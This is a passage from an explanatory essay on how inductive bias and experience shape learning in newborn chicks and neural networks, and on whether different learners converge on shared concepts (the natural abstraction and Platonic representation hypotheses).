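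The training used no labels. The network turned each image into a list of numbers z, and training made the lists for successive images more alike than the lists for images from different moments. For the image at time t, training reduced the quantity

L = −log{[exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) + exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₊₂)/τ)] / Σₖ exp(s(zₜ, zₖ)/τ)},

where s measures similarity, τ is 0.5 and the sum covers all the other images in the batch. Suppose there are twelve others, including the next two. If all twelve are equally similar to the current image, L is −log(2/12), or 1.79. If the next two have a similarity of 0.9 and the other ten have 0.1, L falls to 0.70. Successive images show the same object from slightly different angles, so this rule favours features that stay the same when the angle changes.

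Pandey and colleagues then froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs to tell the two objects apart. When the classifier was trained on labelled images from 11 viewpoint ranges and tested on the twelfth, the transformers did as well as the chicks or better. When it was trained on only one range, they did about as well as the chicks. A convolutional network trained with the same rule outperformed the transformer by 7.3 percent, possibly because of the convolutional network's built-in spatial bias.

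The classifier gave the networks an advantage over the chicks because it learned from labelled images of both objects, while the chicks had no labels and first saw the second object during the test. Pandey and colleagues also ran a test without labels, in which they trained a decoder to reconstruct images of the familiar object from the networks' outputs. They counted a choice as correct if the decoder reconstructed the familiar object with less error than the unfamiliar one. The networks scored 62.1 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

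A linear classifier can also do well on top of an untrained network. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, measured this with three convolutional networks of different depths. The 4-layer network learned from successive images, and the other two learned by matching altered copies of the same image.

| Layers | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
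|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.5 | 77.2 |
| 10 | 60.1 | 88.9 |
| 34 | 76.1 | 80.3 |

Most of the deepest network's score came from its architecture. The 4-layer network performed near chance before training, so it is better evidence that the chamber provides enough experience to learn from.

### Counting a chick's training images

Pandey and colleagues argue that a chick receives a great many images from a single object. They are responding to the common description of transformers as needing far more data than brains, since transformers usually train on millions of photographs while a chick can learn from one object. If a brain learns from a new image every 100 milliseconds and a newborn sleeps half the time, the newborn receives about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in its first week. By this count, the transformer's 80,000 images match what a chick receives in about four hours of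 life.

But the transformer went through its images 100 times, so it processed 8 million in total, more than the chick's estimated 3 million. The chick's figure is rough, because researchers have no established way to count a brain's training images. The comparison is good evidence that a transformer can solve this task without seeing many objects or places. We don't yet know whether it learns as much from each image as a chick does.

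The networks also learned from images that a program had collected. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition (2023)* tested artificial agents that learned to move around the virtual chamber by themselves. Only some agents imprinted, whereas most of the chicks learned to recognise their object from new viewpoints. A learning rule that works on a ready-made set of images may therefore be only part of what a chick needs.

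### The space-time fitting account

Pandey, Lee and colleagues explain these results as space-time fitting. On this account, a newborn's visual system has a vast number of adjustable connections and a general rule for learning from changes over time. It gradually adapts to the way images vary in its surroundings, much as natural selection adapts a species to its environment. They conclude that the newborn brain needs general machinery for learning over time but does not need ready-made features for recognising objects, which revises an earlier conclusion by Wood, one of the team.

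The networks show that such features can be learned from what the chicks saw, but not that the chicks learned them, since a chick born with the features would pass the same test. Pandey and colleagues also compared performance across the 12 viewpoint ranges. Nearly all the networks that learned from successive images matched the chicks' average pattern as closely as a typical chick did. This is some evidence that the chicks and networks use the same method, but very different learners could find the same viewpoints hard because those viewpoints look less like the training view.

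Learning might also begin before hatching. Waves of spontaneous activity spread across a developing animal's retina while its eyes are still in darkness. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of such waves, simulated with settings based on recordings from chicks. The early layers became sensitive to the orientation of lines, while the later layers grouped objects by shape more than colour and had units that responded to larger parts of the image. None of this happened when they scrambled the order of the images.

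This suggests one way a brain could acquire a locality bias. A retinal wave activates neighbouring cells together, creating the kind of correlation that Le Roux and colleagues used to recover the layout of pixels. The brain would learn this bias from activity that the animal's inherited biology produces, so the animal could have it at birth even if no gene specified it directly.

Pandey and colleagues argue from their result that genes need not play a central role, because the transformer had no built-in knowledge of space. However, the transformer processed each image in 8-by-8-pixel patches, which group neighbouring pixels before any learning. A transformer with single-pixel patches, like those of Nguyen and colleagues, would better test whether the waves alone are enough.

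### Experience without temporal smoothness

The rearing experiments closest to learning from scrambled images disrupt how objects change over time. In *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, chicks learned to recognise objects that moved smoothly, but were impaired when raised with objects that moved unsmoothly. Wood and Wood (2018), in *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience*, used the same approach to study recognition from new viewpoints. Later reviews by the same laboratory report that chicks raised with unsmooth motion are less able to tell their object from others and to recognise it from new viewpoints. When an object moves too fast, the chick's memory of it becomes distorted in the direction of motion.

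Matteucci and Zoccolan found similar evidence in a mammal. They raised young rats on natural films with the frames in scrambled order. Every frame was still a natural picture, but the rats developed fewer complex cells, which are cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to a line over a range of positions. The cells' responses also changed abnormally fast.

Temporal order matters for networks too. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, trained networks on views of one virtual object and tested how they grouped 16 new objects (four shapes in four colours). Untrained transformers grouped the objects by colour, but after training, all but the smallest transformer grouped them by shape. Neither transformers nor convolutional networks learned to group by shape when the training images were shuffled.

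The two architectures differed when the images stayed in order but were less varied. Without head movements, or without the views between one place and the next, most transformers became only partly sensitive to shape, while convolutional networks still learned to group objects by shape. A built-in spatial bias can therefore make up for some missing variety in experience, although in these experiments it could not replace temporal order.

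The networks' preference for shape also depended on how the researchers altered the images. They randomly changed the colours during training and turned some pictures grey, which made colour an unreliable guide. In a separate experiment with video from cameras worn by adults, transformers trained without these changes continued to group objects by colour. A simulated retina with colour only near its centre had the same effect as the changes. The anatomy of the eye might therefore contribute to a shape bias, but the simulation was based on the human eye, so it does not explain how chicks come to favour shape.

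Shuffling frames keeps each picture intact but removes the information in the frames' order. A learner could still use that information if a fixed permutation scrambled the pixels, because successive frames would remain as similar as before. The chicks' difficulties with unsmooth motion are therefore weak evidence about whether they could learn from images scrambled this way.

To reproduce in a chick what happens to a network trained on scrambled images, researchers would have to rearrange the signals according to their position on the retina. Raising the chick with a scrambled picture on the wall would not be enough. As the chick moved its head, the picture would slide across its retina as a whole, like any other speckled surface, and neighbouring points on the retina would still receive light from neighbouring points in the room.

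### Line drawings

Chicks need more than smooth motion to learn to recognise objects. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, Wood and Wood (2024) raised some chicks with objects that had coloured or shaded surfaces and others with line drawings of the same objects. The table gives the number of chicks in each group that recognised their object reliably better than chance.

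| What the chicks saw | With surfaces | Line drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Solid object turning through 60 degrees | 11 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
| Solid object turning through a full circle | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Four flat red shapes | 8 of 12 | 1 of 10 |

In the first two experiments, the chicks also imprinted less strongly on the drawings, which could have lowered their scores. The third experiment used the same colour for both groups, and the two groups imprinted equally strongly. Many adult animals can recognise line drawings, but they have already seen real objects. Chicks may need experience with surfaces before they can understand a drawing, perhaps because surfaces help the visual system develop edge detectors.

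A chick that shows no preference between two drawings may still be able to tell them apart, since it might treat both as the same kind of thing. The result also varied between objects. In the first experiment, the six chicks raised with a drawing of one object did better than chance as a group, though worse than chicks that had seen the object's surfaces.

*Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* repeated the comparison with networks. Transformers that learned from successive images failed with line drawings, as the chicks did, while convolutional networks succeeded with both kinds of object. The convolutional networks' built-in bias thus let them learn from experience that was insufficient for most chicks. The shared failure suggests that transformers are the better model of a newborn chick, but it is weaker evidence than a shared success would be, because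 learners can fail for unrelated reasons.

### Objects that disappear from view

Chicks also expect things to continue to exist when they are out of sight, and contrary experience does not easily remove this expectation. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) studied the expectation, called object permanence, in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*. They raised eight chicks for four days with a virtual object that was never hidden, then tested them by moving the object behind one of two screens. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen. In a harder version, a screen moved in front of the object and carried it away, and seven of the eight still chose correctly.

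Eight other chicks saw the object go behind a screen thousands of times. For four of them it came back from behind the same screen, and for the other four it always reappeared from behind the opposite one, as if it had teleported. All eight later waited near the screen where the object had disappeared, and the two groups behaved almost identically. Wood and colleagues interpret this as an inductive bias that develops before hatching, possibly through retinal waves, and then resists change. That resistance has limits, since chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place do worse on such tests.

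Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and theories of the brain, offers another explanation in *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, a blog post he describes as quick and poorly researched. He suggests that the behaviour may come from the superior colliculus (called the optic tectum in birds), a part of the brainstem that directs an animal towards important events. An inherited algorithm there could track where the animal last saw something worth approaching. Since this algorithm would not learn from experience, thousands of contrary examples would not change it, and "inductive bias" would be the wrong term for it.

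The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures only where the chicks stand. A chick might have learned that the object would reappear on the other side and still have gone to where it last saw it. According to Byrnes, the object stayed hidden for up to 20 seconds during rearing, so the chick lost little by waiting at the wrong screen. It would help to measure what the chicks expect separately from what they approach.

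The result is also hard to use as evidence for or against space-time fitting. The networks in that work link images that are no more than 300 milliseconds apart. A learner with such a short memory could not discover where an object goes during a gap of several seconds, so it too would fail to learn the teleporting rule. But that limit alone would not explain why the chicks chose the natural screen.

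### Predispositions for colour

Newborn chicks also have colour biases. In *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain*, Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2025) exposed chicks to an artificial companion of one colour, then measured their responses to other colours between red and yellow or between blue and green. A model without bias did not fit the responses, which fell off unevenly on the two sides of the familiar colour. The chicks sometimes preferred a colour they had never seen, and they learned faster about colours that are rare in nature.

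A Bayesian model fitted the responses better. In this model, chicks start with a preference for some colours and update it with experience. Wang and colleagues conclude that evolution has prepared chicks to generalise from very few examples.

These findings count against the idea that a newborn chick is a blank learner, but they are compatible with a weaker form of space-time fitting. A chick could inherit preferences for certain colours and still learn to recognise shapes with general machinery. The preferences might also affect what a chick approaches more than how it perceives things. Even the untrained transformers had a bias towards grouping objects by colour.

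### Networks raised on noise, patterns and children's views

Researchers can vary a network's experience far more widely than an animal's. In *Learning from natural images untangles number sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how experience affects the way networks represent quantities they were not trained to recognise. They showed networks pictures of black and white dots and studied how the networks represented the total number of dots and the proportion that were white.

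AlexNet, an early convolutional network, could compare numbers of dots almost as well before training as after it. A linear classifier using its internal activity was right 84.5 percent of the time before training and 85.4 percent after training on ImageNet photographs. Training helped more when two quantities conflicted, raising accuracy from 49.9 percent, about chance, to 60.6 percent. For example, three white dots out of four is a higher proportion than five out of ten, but fewer white dots.

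Cho and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change in how the network represents number and proportion. They found the direction in which its activity varied with each quantity, then measured the angle between the two directions, which is 90 degrees when they are entirely separate. In all 12 models they examined, including convolutional networks and transformers, training on natural images increased this angle and reduced the overlap between responses to different combinations of number and proportion.

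They also compared ten training states of AlexNet. When the network was trained without labels on only synthetic images, the two quantities became more separate as the images became more structured, from noise through striped gratings and images with natural-like statistics to computer-generated patterns. The computer-generated patterns produced more separation than photographs did with the same learning method, so a network can learn useful structure from unnatural images if they contain enough of it. Training on photographs with shuffled labels left the quantities less separate than in an untrained network, which shows that natural images can be of little help if the training task is arbitrary.

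Some built-in assumptions remain when the network is trained on synthetic images. AlexNet is convolutional, and the training method matched different crops of the same image, which keep neighbouring pixels together. The experiment therefore changes what the network sees but keeps its locality, which is nearly the reverse of applying a fixed permutation.

One of the ten training states imitated human development by gradually improving the network's sharpness, contrast and colour vision, a method from *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025). This state still separated the two quantities. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly trained networks on videos that changed from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp.

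Other researchers have trained networks on video from cameras worn by young children. Pandey, Lee and colleagues report that these networks learned to recognise objects and separate them from their backgrounds in ways that resemble human vision, and that their internal activity predicted responses in several areas of the visual system. A child's everyday surroundings therefore contain enough information for a network to learn some human-like abilities. But the camera records what the child has chosen to look at and pick up, so the network benefits from the choices of a child whose visual system already works.

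### From chicks to people

Birds and mammals process sensory signals with circuits of similar cell types and connections, although the cells form clusters in bird brains and layers in mammal brains. This similarity and the results from rats raised on scrambled films suggest that birds are not the only animals that need smooth visual experience. People may need it too, since adults also link views of an object in memory when they see them in succession.

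Specific abilities and the ages at which they appear are less likely to carry over from chicks to humans. A chick has to follow its mother within days, so evolution may have given it skills that human infants acquire later or in another way. Imprinting is also a strong attachment to one object, formed during a limited period. A chick can stay near that object without having learned a category, while someone reading scrambled digits has to assign many different images to each of ten labels.

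The evidence on locality is more direct. Pandey and colleagues cite studies that found retinotopic maps in newborn monkeys and human infants, so a person's visual system probably has much of its local organisation before much visual experience. Activity before birth could have helped form these maps, so their early appearance does not prove that genes specify them in detail.

Smooth change also matters when interpreting tests with scrambled digits. Animals learn about objects from views that change gradually as the animal or the object moves, whereas a set of separate digits has no such continuity even before scrambling. People might learn a fixed permutation more easily from a scrambled film, in which a moving object's pixels change together, than from thousands of unrelated pictures.

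## Whether different biases mean different concepts

Two learners with different biases and experience can give the same answers but may use different concepts to reach them. A concept here means a way of grouping things that also covers cases the learner has never encountered.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that many kinds of learner in the same world converge on the same concepts, including those people use. An abstraction is a summary of a thing that leaves out most of its detail but keeps what helps predict its effects elsewhere. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2021 introduction to the idea, gives the example of an astronomer who treats a star as a single point with a mass. This leaves out almost everything about the star but is enough to predict the paths of distant planets.

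Such summaries work because most details matter less with distance. Suppose the star's mass sat in two equal lumps on the line to a planet, one in front of the star's centre and one behind it, each offset by 1 percent of the planet's distance from the centre. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so treating the star as a point would give an error of (1/0.99² + 1/1.01²)/2 − 1, or 0.03 percent. For a planet at a tenth of that distance, the error would be 3 percent.

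In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability means that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. Human-compatibility means that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence means that a wide variety of learners learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth regards the first two claims as empirical and convergence as mathematical.

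The 2021 introduction credits John Maxwell with distinguishing a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. In the strong version, all capable learners reach the same set of natural concepts. In the weak version, the world has a limited set of useful concepts, and different learners use different ones. Polynesian sailors navigated with concepts that modern sailors would struggle to follow, which counts against the strong version more than the weak one.

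Wentworth is interested in the hypothesis because, if it holds, a network trained only to predict the world might already contain the concepts people care about, and engineers could look for them there. In a comment on the introduction, he gave at least an 85 percent chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he was less sure about human values themselves.

### The argument from unnatural inputs

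Scrambled images suggest an argument against convergence:

1. A learner's examples fit many generalisations equally well, and its inductive bias determines which one it adopts.
2. A concept is a generalisation, because it covers cases the learner has not met.
3. Networks and people have different inductive biases, as scrambled images show.
4. Networks and people may therefore have different concepts even where they give the same answers.

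In the three-pixel puzzle, for example, the left-pixel rule and the counting rule both fit the teacher's labels but disagree about new pictures.

The conclusion is only that concepts may differ, so the dispute is about how often and how much they differ. The third premise is also weaker than it looks, because nobody has trained people on thousands of images scrambled in the same way. The evidence for a difference in bias comes mostly from other tasks, such as the experiments in which people kept using shape when another feature predicted the category better.

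### Whether data can outweigh bias

Wentworth also replies to the first premise in his comment. He argues that for a very wide range of priors (what a learner favours before it has any data), "the data should completely swamp the effect of the prior".

Suppose a learner favours a wrong concept over the right one by a million to one. The two concepts disagree on one picture in 10,000, and the teacher's labels are 99 percent reliable. Each correctly labelled picture on which they disagree then multiplies the odds in favour of the right concept by 0.99/0.01, or 99. Three such pictures fall just short of overcoming the million-to-one bias, so the learner needs four. It would see that many in about 40,000 pictures, which is few by the standards of modern training.

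But if the concepts agree on every picture the learner sees, each picture supports them equally, and the odds stay at a million to one no matter how many pictures there are. Data can outweigh a prior only when the data include cases where the concepts disagree.

A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives a possible example. Human perception seems to have a stronger bias than neural networks towards smooth rules, under which a tiny change in the picture changes the answer only slightly. Networks are therefore vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes that alter a network's answer but are too small for a person to notice. Ordinary photographs contain few such changes, so they do little to favour a smooth rule over a jagged one. The commenter suggests that a proof of convergence may need to make assumptions about the learner's bias.

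Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, rejects the question of whether data or bias matters more. He argues that if we fix only one of them, a learner could still end up with almost any rule. He accepts that people and networks share a bias towards simplicity, since both generalise well, and the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues support this for networks. However, any learner that generalises from real data must have that bias. Even if people and networks shared 99 percent of their biases, the remaining 1 percent could still lead to important differences, for example in what an AI system aims for.

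### Richer input and different senses

Some apparent differences in bias may be differences in experience. The 2021 introduction makes this point about networks that rely on texture. People learn from a moving, three-dimensional world, while an image classifier learns only from snapshots, so a network trained on video should rely more on shape. The experiments with virtual chicks partly support this prediction, because networks learned to group objects by shape only when their images came in the right order. On this view, the third premise is mistaken because it treats the effects of a learner's experience as part of its bias.

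Another commenter on the introduction argues that learners with different senses can still converge, because any system has one best summary and learners pick up different parts of it depending on what they can detect. A learner with a black-and-white camera would miss the concept of blue but could still share its other concepts with a learner that has a colour camera.

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical blog post, uses the same two cameras to argue the opposite, that if changing the camera can remove a concept, the concept depends on the learner as well as the world. The post makes similar arguments about learners' constraints and goals, using a game in which the player moves a cursor around a board of 6 by 6 squares and flips them between black and white. One player earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. This player would need the concept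 of a top half if its memory were limited, but with unlimited memory it could store a separate rule for each of the 36 squares instead. Another player, which earns points for a white rim and a black middle, would divide the same board differently.

The post concludes that learners converge only if they have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. With so many conditions, the hypothesis is close to the trivial claim that identical learners have identical concepts.

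A defender of the hypothesis fully accepts only one of these conditions, that learners need mostly the same surroundings. Different senses delay convergence but do not prevent it. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, for instance, but they developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. The defender adds that it would count against the hypothesis if learners with fairly general abilities but different goals and constraints failed to converge. A narrow learner may use only a few of the natural concepts, while a capable one would need enormously more computation or data to avoid them all.

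### Which concepts are cheap to learn

The defender assumes that the same concepts take few bits to specify for every learner. Scrambling the board in the game shows how this can fail. There are 9,075,135,300 ways to choose 18 squares out of 36. To a player that knows nothing about the layout, the top half is one of these sets, and specifying it takes about 33 bits, almost as many as the 36 needed to mark each square as in or out. A player that knows which squares are in which row can specify the top half in about 4 bits.

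The squares can be arranged in 36! ways, so learning the right layout takes log₂(36!), or about 138 bits, however many concepts are learned afterwards. A player that needs four concepts or fewer would do better to memorise sets of squares, since four concepts would take 132 bits that way and 154 bits if the player learned the layout first. Five concepts would take 165 bits without the layout and 158 with it, so learning the layout first takes fewer bits from the fifth concept on.

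This supports the defender's condition about general abilities. Working out which pixels are neighbours would be of little use to a network that learns a single task from scrambled images, but very useful to a learner that has to handle many tasks in the same world. But a learner won't necessarily work out the layout just because it would help. Ingrosso and Goldt's networks, for example, did not always use the layout when the data contained it.

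### Locality in a cortex that learns from scratch

How far people's concepts could differ from a network's also depends on what the human brain starts with. Steven Byrnes argues that more than 90 percent of the brain, including the whole cortex, learns from scratch, by which he means that these parts produce useless signals at first and become useful only through learning. They still have inherited features, such as the learning rule and the broad pattern of connections.

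Jan, a reader with a background in neuroscience, doubted that a brain could learn everything from scratch in the time available. He pointed out that researchers had turned to convolutional networks because fully connected ones classified images poorly and needed a built-in bias toward local patterns. Byrnes replied that a convolutional network has this bias and still learns from scratch, since its weights start out random.

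Jan accepted that a bias can lie in the wiring, the learning rule or the starting weights, but saw no reason to assume that the brain's starting weights are free of bias. He said that cells in the visual cortex respond to lines of particular orientations even in animals that have never opened their eyes. Byrnes asked whether this was still true without retinal waves. Jan replied that blocking these waves disrupts the cortex substantially, and that mice with less orderly waves cannot track moving stripes properly.

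The exchange leaves little disagreement that the cortex has a locality bias, but it is still unclear whether the bias comes from the wiring, the initial strength of connections or early activity. Even if Byrnes is right, people do not start out like a fully connected network with random weights. A cortex that learns from scratch could still have wiring that favours nearby points, and its concepts could reflect that bias.

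### What the permutation case can show

The argument that different biases mean different concepts needs care when applied to a fully connected network, even though this network handles scrambled images best. The equivariance proof pairs a network trained on ordinary digits with an equally likely network trained on scrambled ones. The second network responds to a scrambled 5 exactly as the first responds to the ordinary 5, in every internal unit as well as in the final answer.

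Apart from the order of its inputs, the twin's concept of a 5 is exactly as human-like or as alien as the original's. We therefore can't infer which kind of concept a fully connected network has from its success on scrambled digits. The scrambled digits look strange only to someone who doesn't have the list that reverses the permutation, so a learner that can read them need not have a strange concept of a 5.

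The success shows that the network's starting bias does not favour neighbouring pixels. This supports the third premise if people have such a bias, but showing that people and the network have different concepts requires new test cases. Suppose we move every digit three pixels to the right. A person still recognises a 5 as a 5. A fully connected network's initial bias does not favour this shift over the vast number of other possible rearrangements of the pixels. If the network recognises shifted digits, it must be because its training digits varied in position or because the shifted digits still overlap with the originals. Two learners that agree on every centred digit could therefore disagree on the shifted ones.

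### Images that look the same to a network

Researchers can also construct cases on which people and networks disagree. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* by searching for model metamers, which are pictures that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph. In research on human vision, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look identical, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow.

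To make one, the researchers recorded the activity that a photograph produced at a chosen stage of the network. They then started with random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, until it produced almost the same activity. They kept the resulting image only if its activity matched the photograph's much more closely than random pairs of pictures match each other, and if the network put it in the same category as the photograph.

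Every network that discards information has metamers. A layer that computes 100 weighted sums of 784 pixels, for example, leaves at least 684 independent directions in which a picture can change without affecting any of the sums. If people ignore the same changes as the network, they should still recognise the object in the metamer.

In the first experiment, 22 people sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. The metamers came from five networks trained on ImageNet, including the two that ranked highest at the time for predicting brain activity. People recognised metamers from the early stages but were close to guessing on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. A second experiment, with five networks trained on larger collections, gave similar results, as did tests of networks trained without labels and networks for recognising speech.

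Texture bias does not explain the difference. Training on pictures with altered textures makes networks rely more on shape, but when Feather and colleagues tested two networks trained this way, the networks' metamers were no easier to recognise. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to fool it, did make metamers easier to recognise, though those from the last stages were still harder to recognise than natural pictures. Among adversarially trained networks, those that were harder to fool did not have significantly more recognisable metamers, so the benefit did not simply come from being harder to fool.

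Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers too. How well people recognised the metamers from a given stage correlated closely with how well other networks did. The differences are therefore mostly specific to each network, rather than a general difference between people and networks. Networks trained on the same photographs learned to ignore different things, which is a problem for convergence.

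The result is also the most direct support for the argument's conclusion. A network can classify photographs correctly and still treat a bear and a patch of static as the same thing. But the static is very unlike anything in the training data, so nothing in training required the network to tell the two apart. A defender of natural abstractions could therefore reply that the hypothesis covers only what learners do in the world they share.

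Nobody can make metamers for an individual person, because that would require a complete record of the person's brain activity. People may therefore have blind spots of their own. Feather and colleagues doubt this because changes to training and architecture reduced such blind spots in networks, which suggests that a recognition system need not have them. But people may still have them, since this evidence only shows that they are partly avoidable.

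Passing the test would not prove much either. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself. The test detects changes that a network ignores and people notice, but not the reverse.

### Predicting the brain and rating distortions

Tests of how well a network predicts brain activity give different results. Feather and colleagues compared the two kinds of test for 26 vision networks and found no significant relation between them in any of four visual areas. Most of the brain scores came from regression, which finds the weighted combination of a network's features that best predicts a brain cell's response. Regression can give almost no weight to features the brain lacks. It therefore measures whether the network contains the information needed to predict the brain's responses, and can miss what else the network responds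 to or ignores.

Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, tested whether the distortions that most changed a vision transformer's output were also the ones people rated as most damaging. They used a public collection of 3,000 distorted pictures, made by applying 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths to each of 25 photographs.

Larger transformers matched people less well. Training on ten times as many different photographs made little difference when the total number of pictures processed stayed the same, but showing the network the same photographs more often lowered the match. Stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of photographs) and stronger regularisation (methods that discourage a network from memorising its training set) also lowered it. Most of these changes usually improve classification, and Hernández-Cámara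 and colleagues conclude that accuracy trades off against human-like perception.

This trade-off concerns sensitivity to visible damage, which is different from having the same concepts. A person can see that a photograph of a dog is badly blurred and still easily recognize the dog. Augmentation trains a network to ignore many such changes, so it can lower the network's score on image-quality tasks while making its categories more stable. In Demircan and colleagues' learning tasks, networks with more adjustable weights tended to predict people's choices better. The two results are compatible because these learning tasks were about meaning, not image quality.

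### Agreement between networks

Much of the recent evidence for convergence comes from comparing networks with one another. A network's representation of a picture is the list of unit activities that the picture produces. In 2024, Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if the networks have different designs and learn from different kinds of data.

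The evidence depends on how researchers compare two networks, which may have different numbers of units. They usually give both networks the same pictures and compare how the pictures relate to one another in each network's responses. The table describes four common measures.

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) | Whether each picture has the same closest neighbours in both networks | How far apart the pictures are |
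| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Whether the overall pattern of similarities is the same | Small differences within groups |
| Procrustes distance | Whether one set of points fits the other after rotation | Shared structure that one network has stretched or bent |
| SVCCA | Whether the main directions of variation match after a linear transformation | Differences in distance that such a transformation removes |

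CKA compares two tables of similarities. If Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of pictures i and j in one network and Lᵢⱼ their similarity in the other, both measured from the average picture, then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

For example, suppose two networks each place three animals and three vehicles along a line. One puts the animals at 0, 1 and 3 and the vehicles at 100, 101 and 103. The other puts them at 0, 2 and 3 and at 100, 102 and 103. CKA is 0.9999 because the large gap between animals and vehicles dominates the result. But the middle animal and the middle vehicle have different nearest neighbours in the two networks, so the overlap is four out of six. Distances can also change without changing nearest neighbours. If one network spread its vehicles five times as far apart, every picture would keep the same nearest neighbour.

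The size of a network can distort these scores. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) cites a result by Kornblith and others that a measure unaffected by reversible linear transformations normally cannot distinguish two networks if both have at least as many units as there are test pictures. With 100 pictures and 1,000 units, some linear transformation will turn one network's responses into the other's even if the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks could then appear to converge just because they are larger.

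Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for such effects. They estimated the score expected by chance by shuffling the pairing between two networks' responses, so one network's response to a dog might be compared with the other's response to a bus. The pictures themselves were not scrambled. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall pattern disappeared. The networks still matched in which pictures were closest neighbours, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which networks converge only on these local neighbour relations.

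Other papers disagree about how much of the original claim still holds. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends it to the human brain, but notes that similarity is linked to performance only when it is measured by nearest-neighbour overlap. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. A drop in CKA with steady neighbour overlap therefore does not necessarily mean that networks agree locally and disagree globally.

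*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reviews four studies that used different criteria and reached conflicting conclusions about the same models. It proposes choosing a criterion for convergence first, then training networks repeatedly from independent random starts and measuring how often two of them meet it. If pairs rarely meet the criterion under any of the training conditions the researchers try, convergence in that sense is unlikely. This would test the natural abstraction hypothesis better than comparing finished networks, because it could show which conditions produce agreement.

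Agreement between networks is also weak evidence that learners in general would converge. Most of these networks learned from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write. They could agree because the world has natural divisions, or because they all learned from data that reflects how people divide it.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even if networks converge on a shared statistical model of their data, this does not establish that they represent a single underlying reality. The paper refers to the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about what determines the content of a representation. If an internal state occurs both for horses and for cows on a dark night, does it represent horses, with occasional mistakes, or anything that is either a horse or a cow in the dark?

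Model metamers are a concrete case of this problem. A photograph of a bear and a patch of static can produce the same activity in a network. Similarity scores calculated from natural photographs cannot show whether the network's concept is "bear" or "bear or static of this kind", because the photographs include no such static. Two networks could give every bear photograph the same nearest neighbours and still classify entirely different kinds of static as bears.
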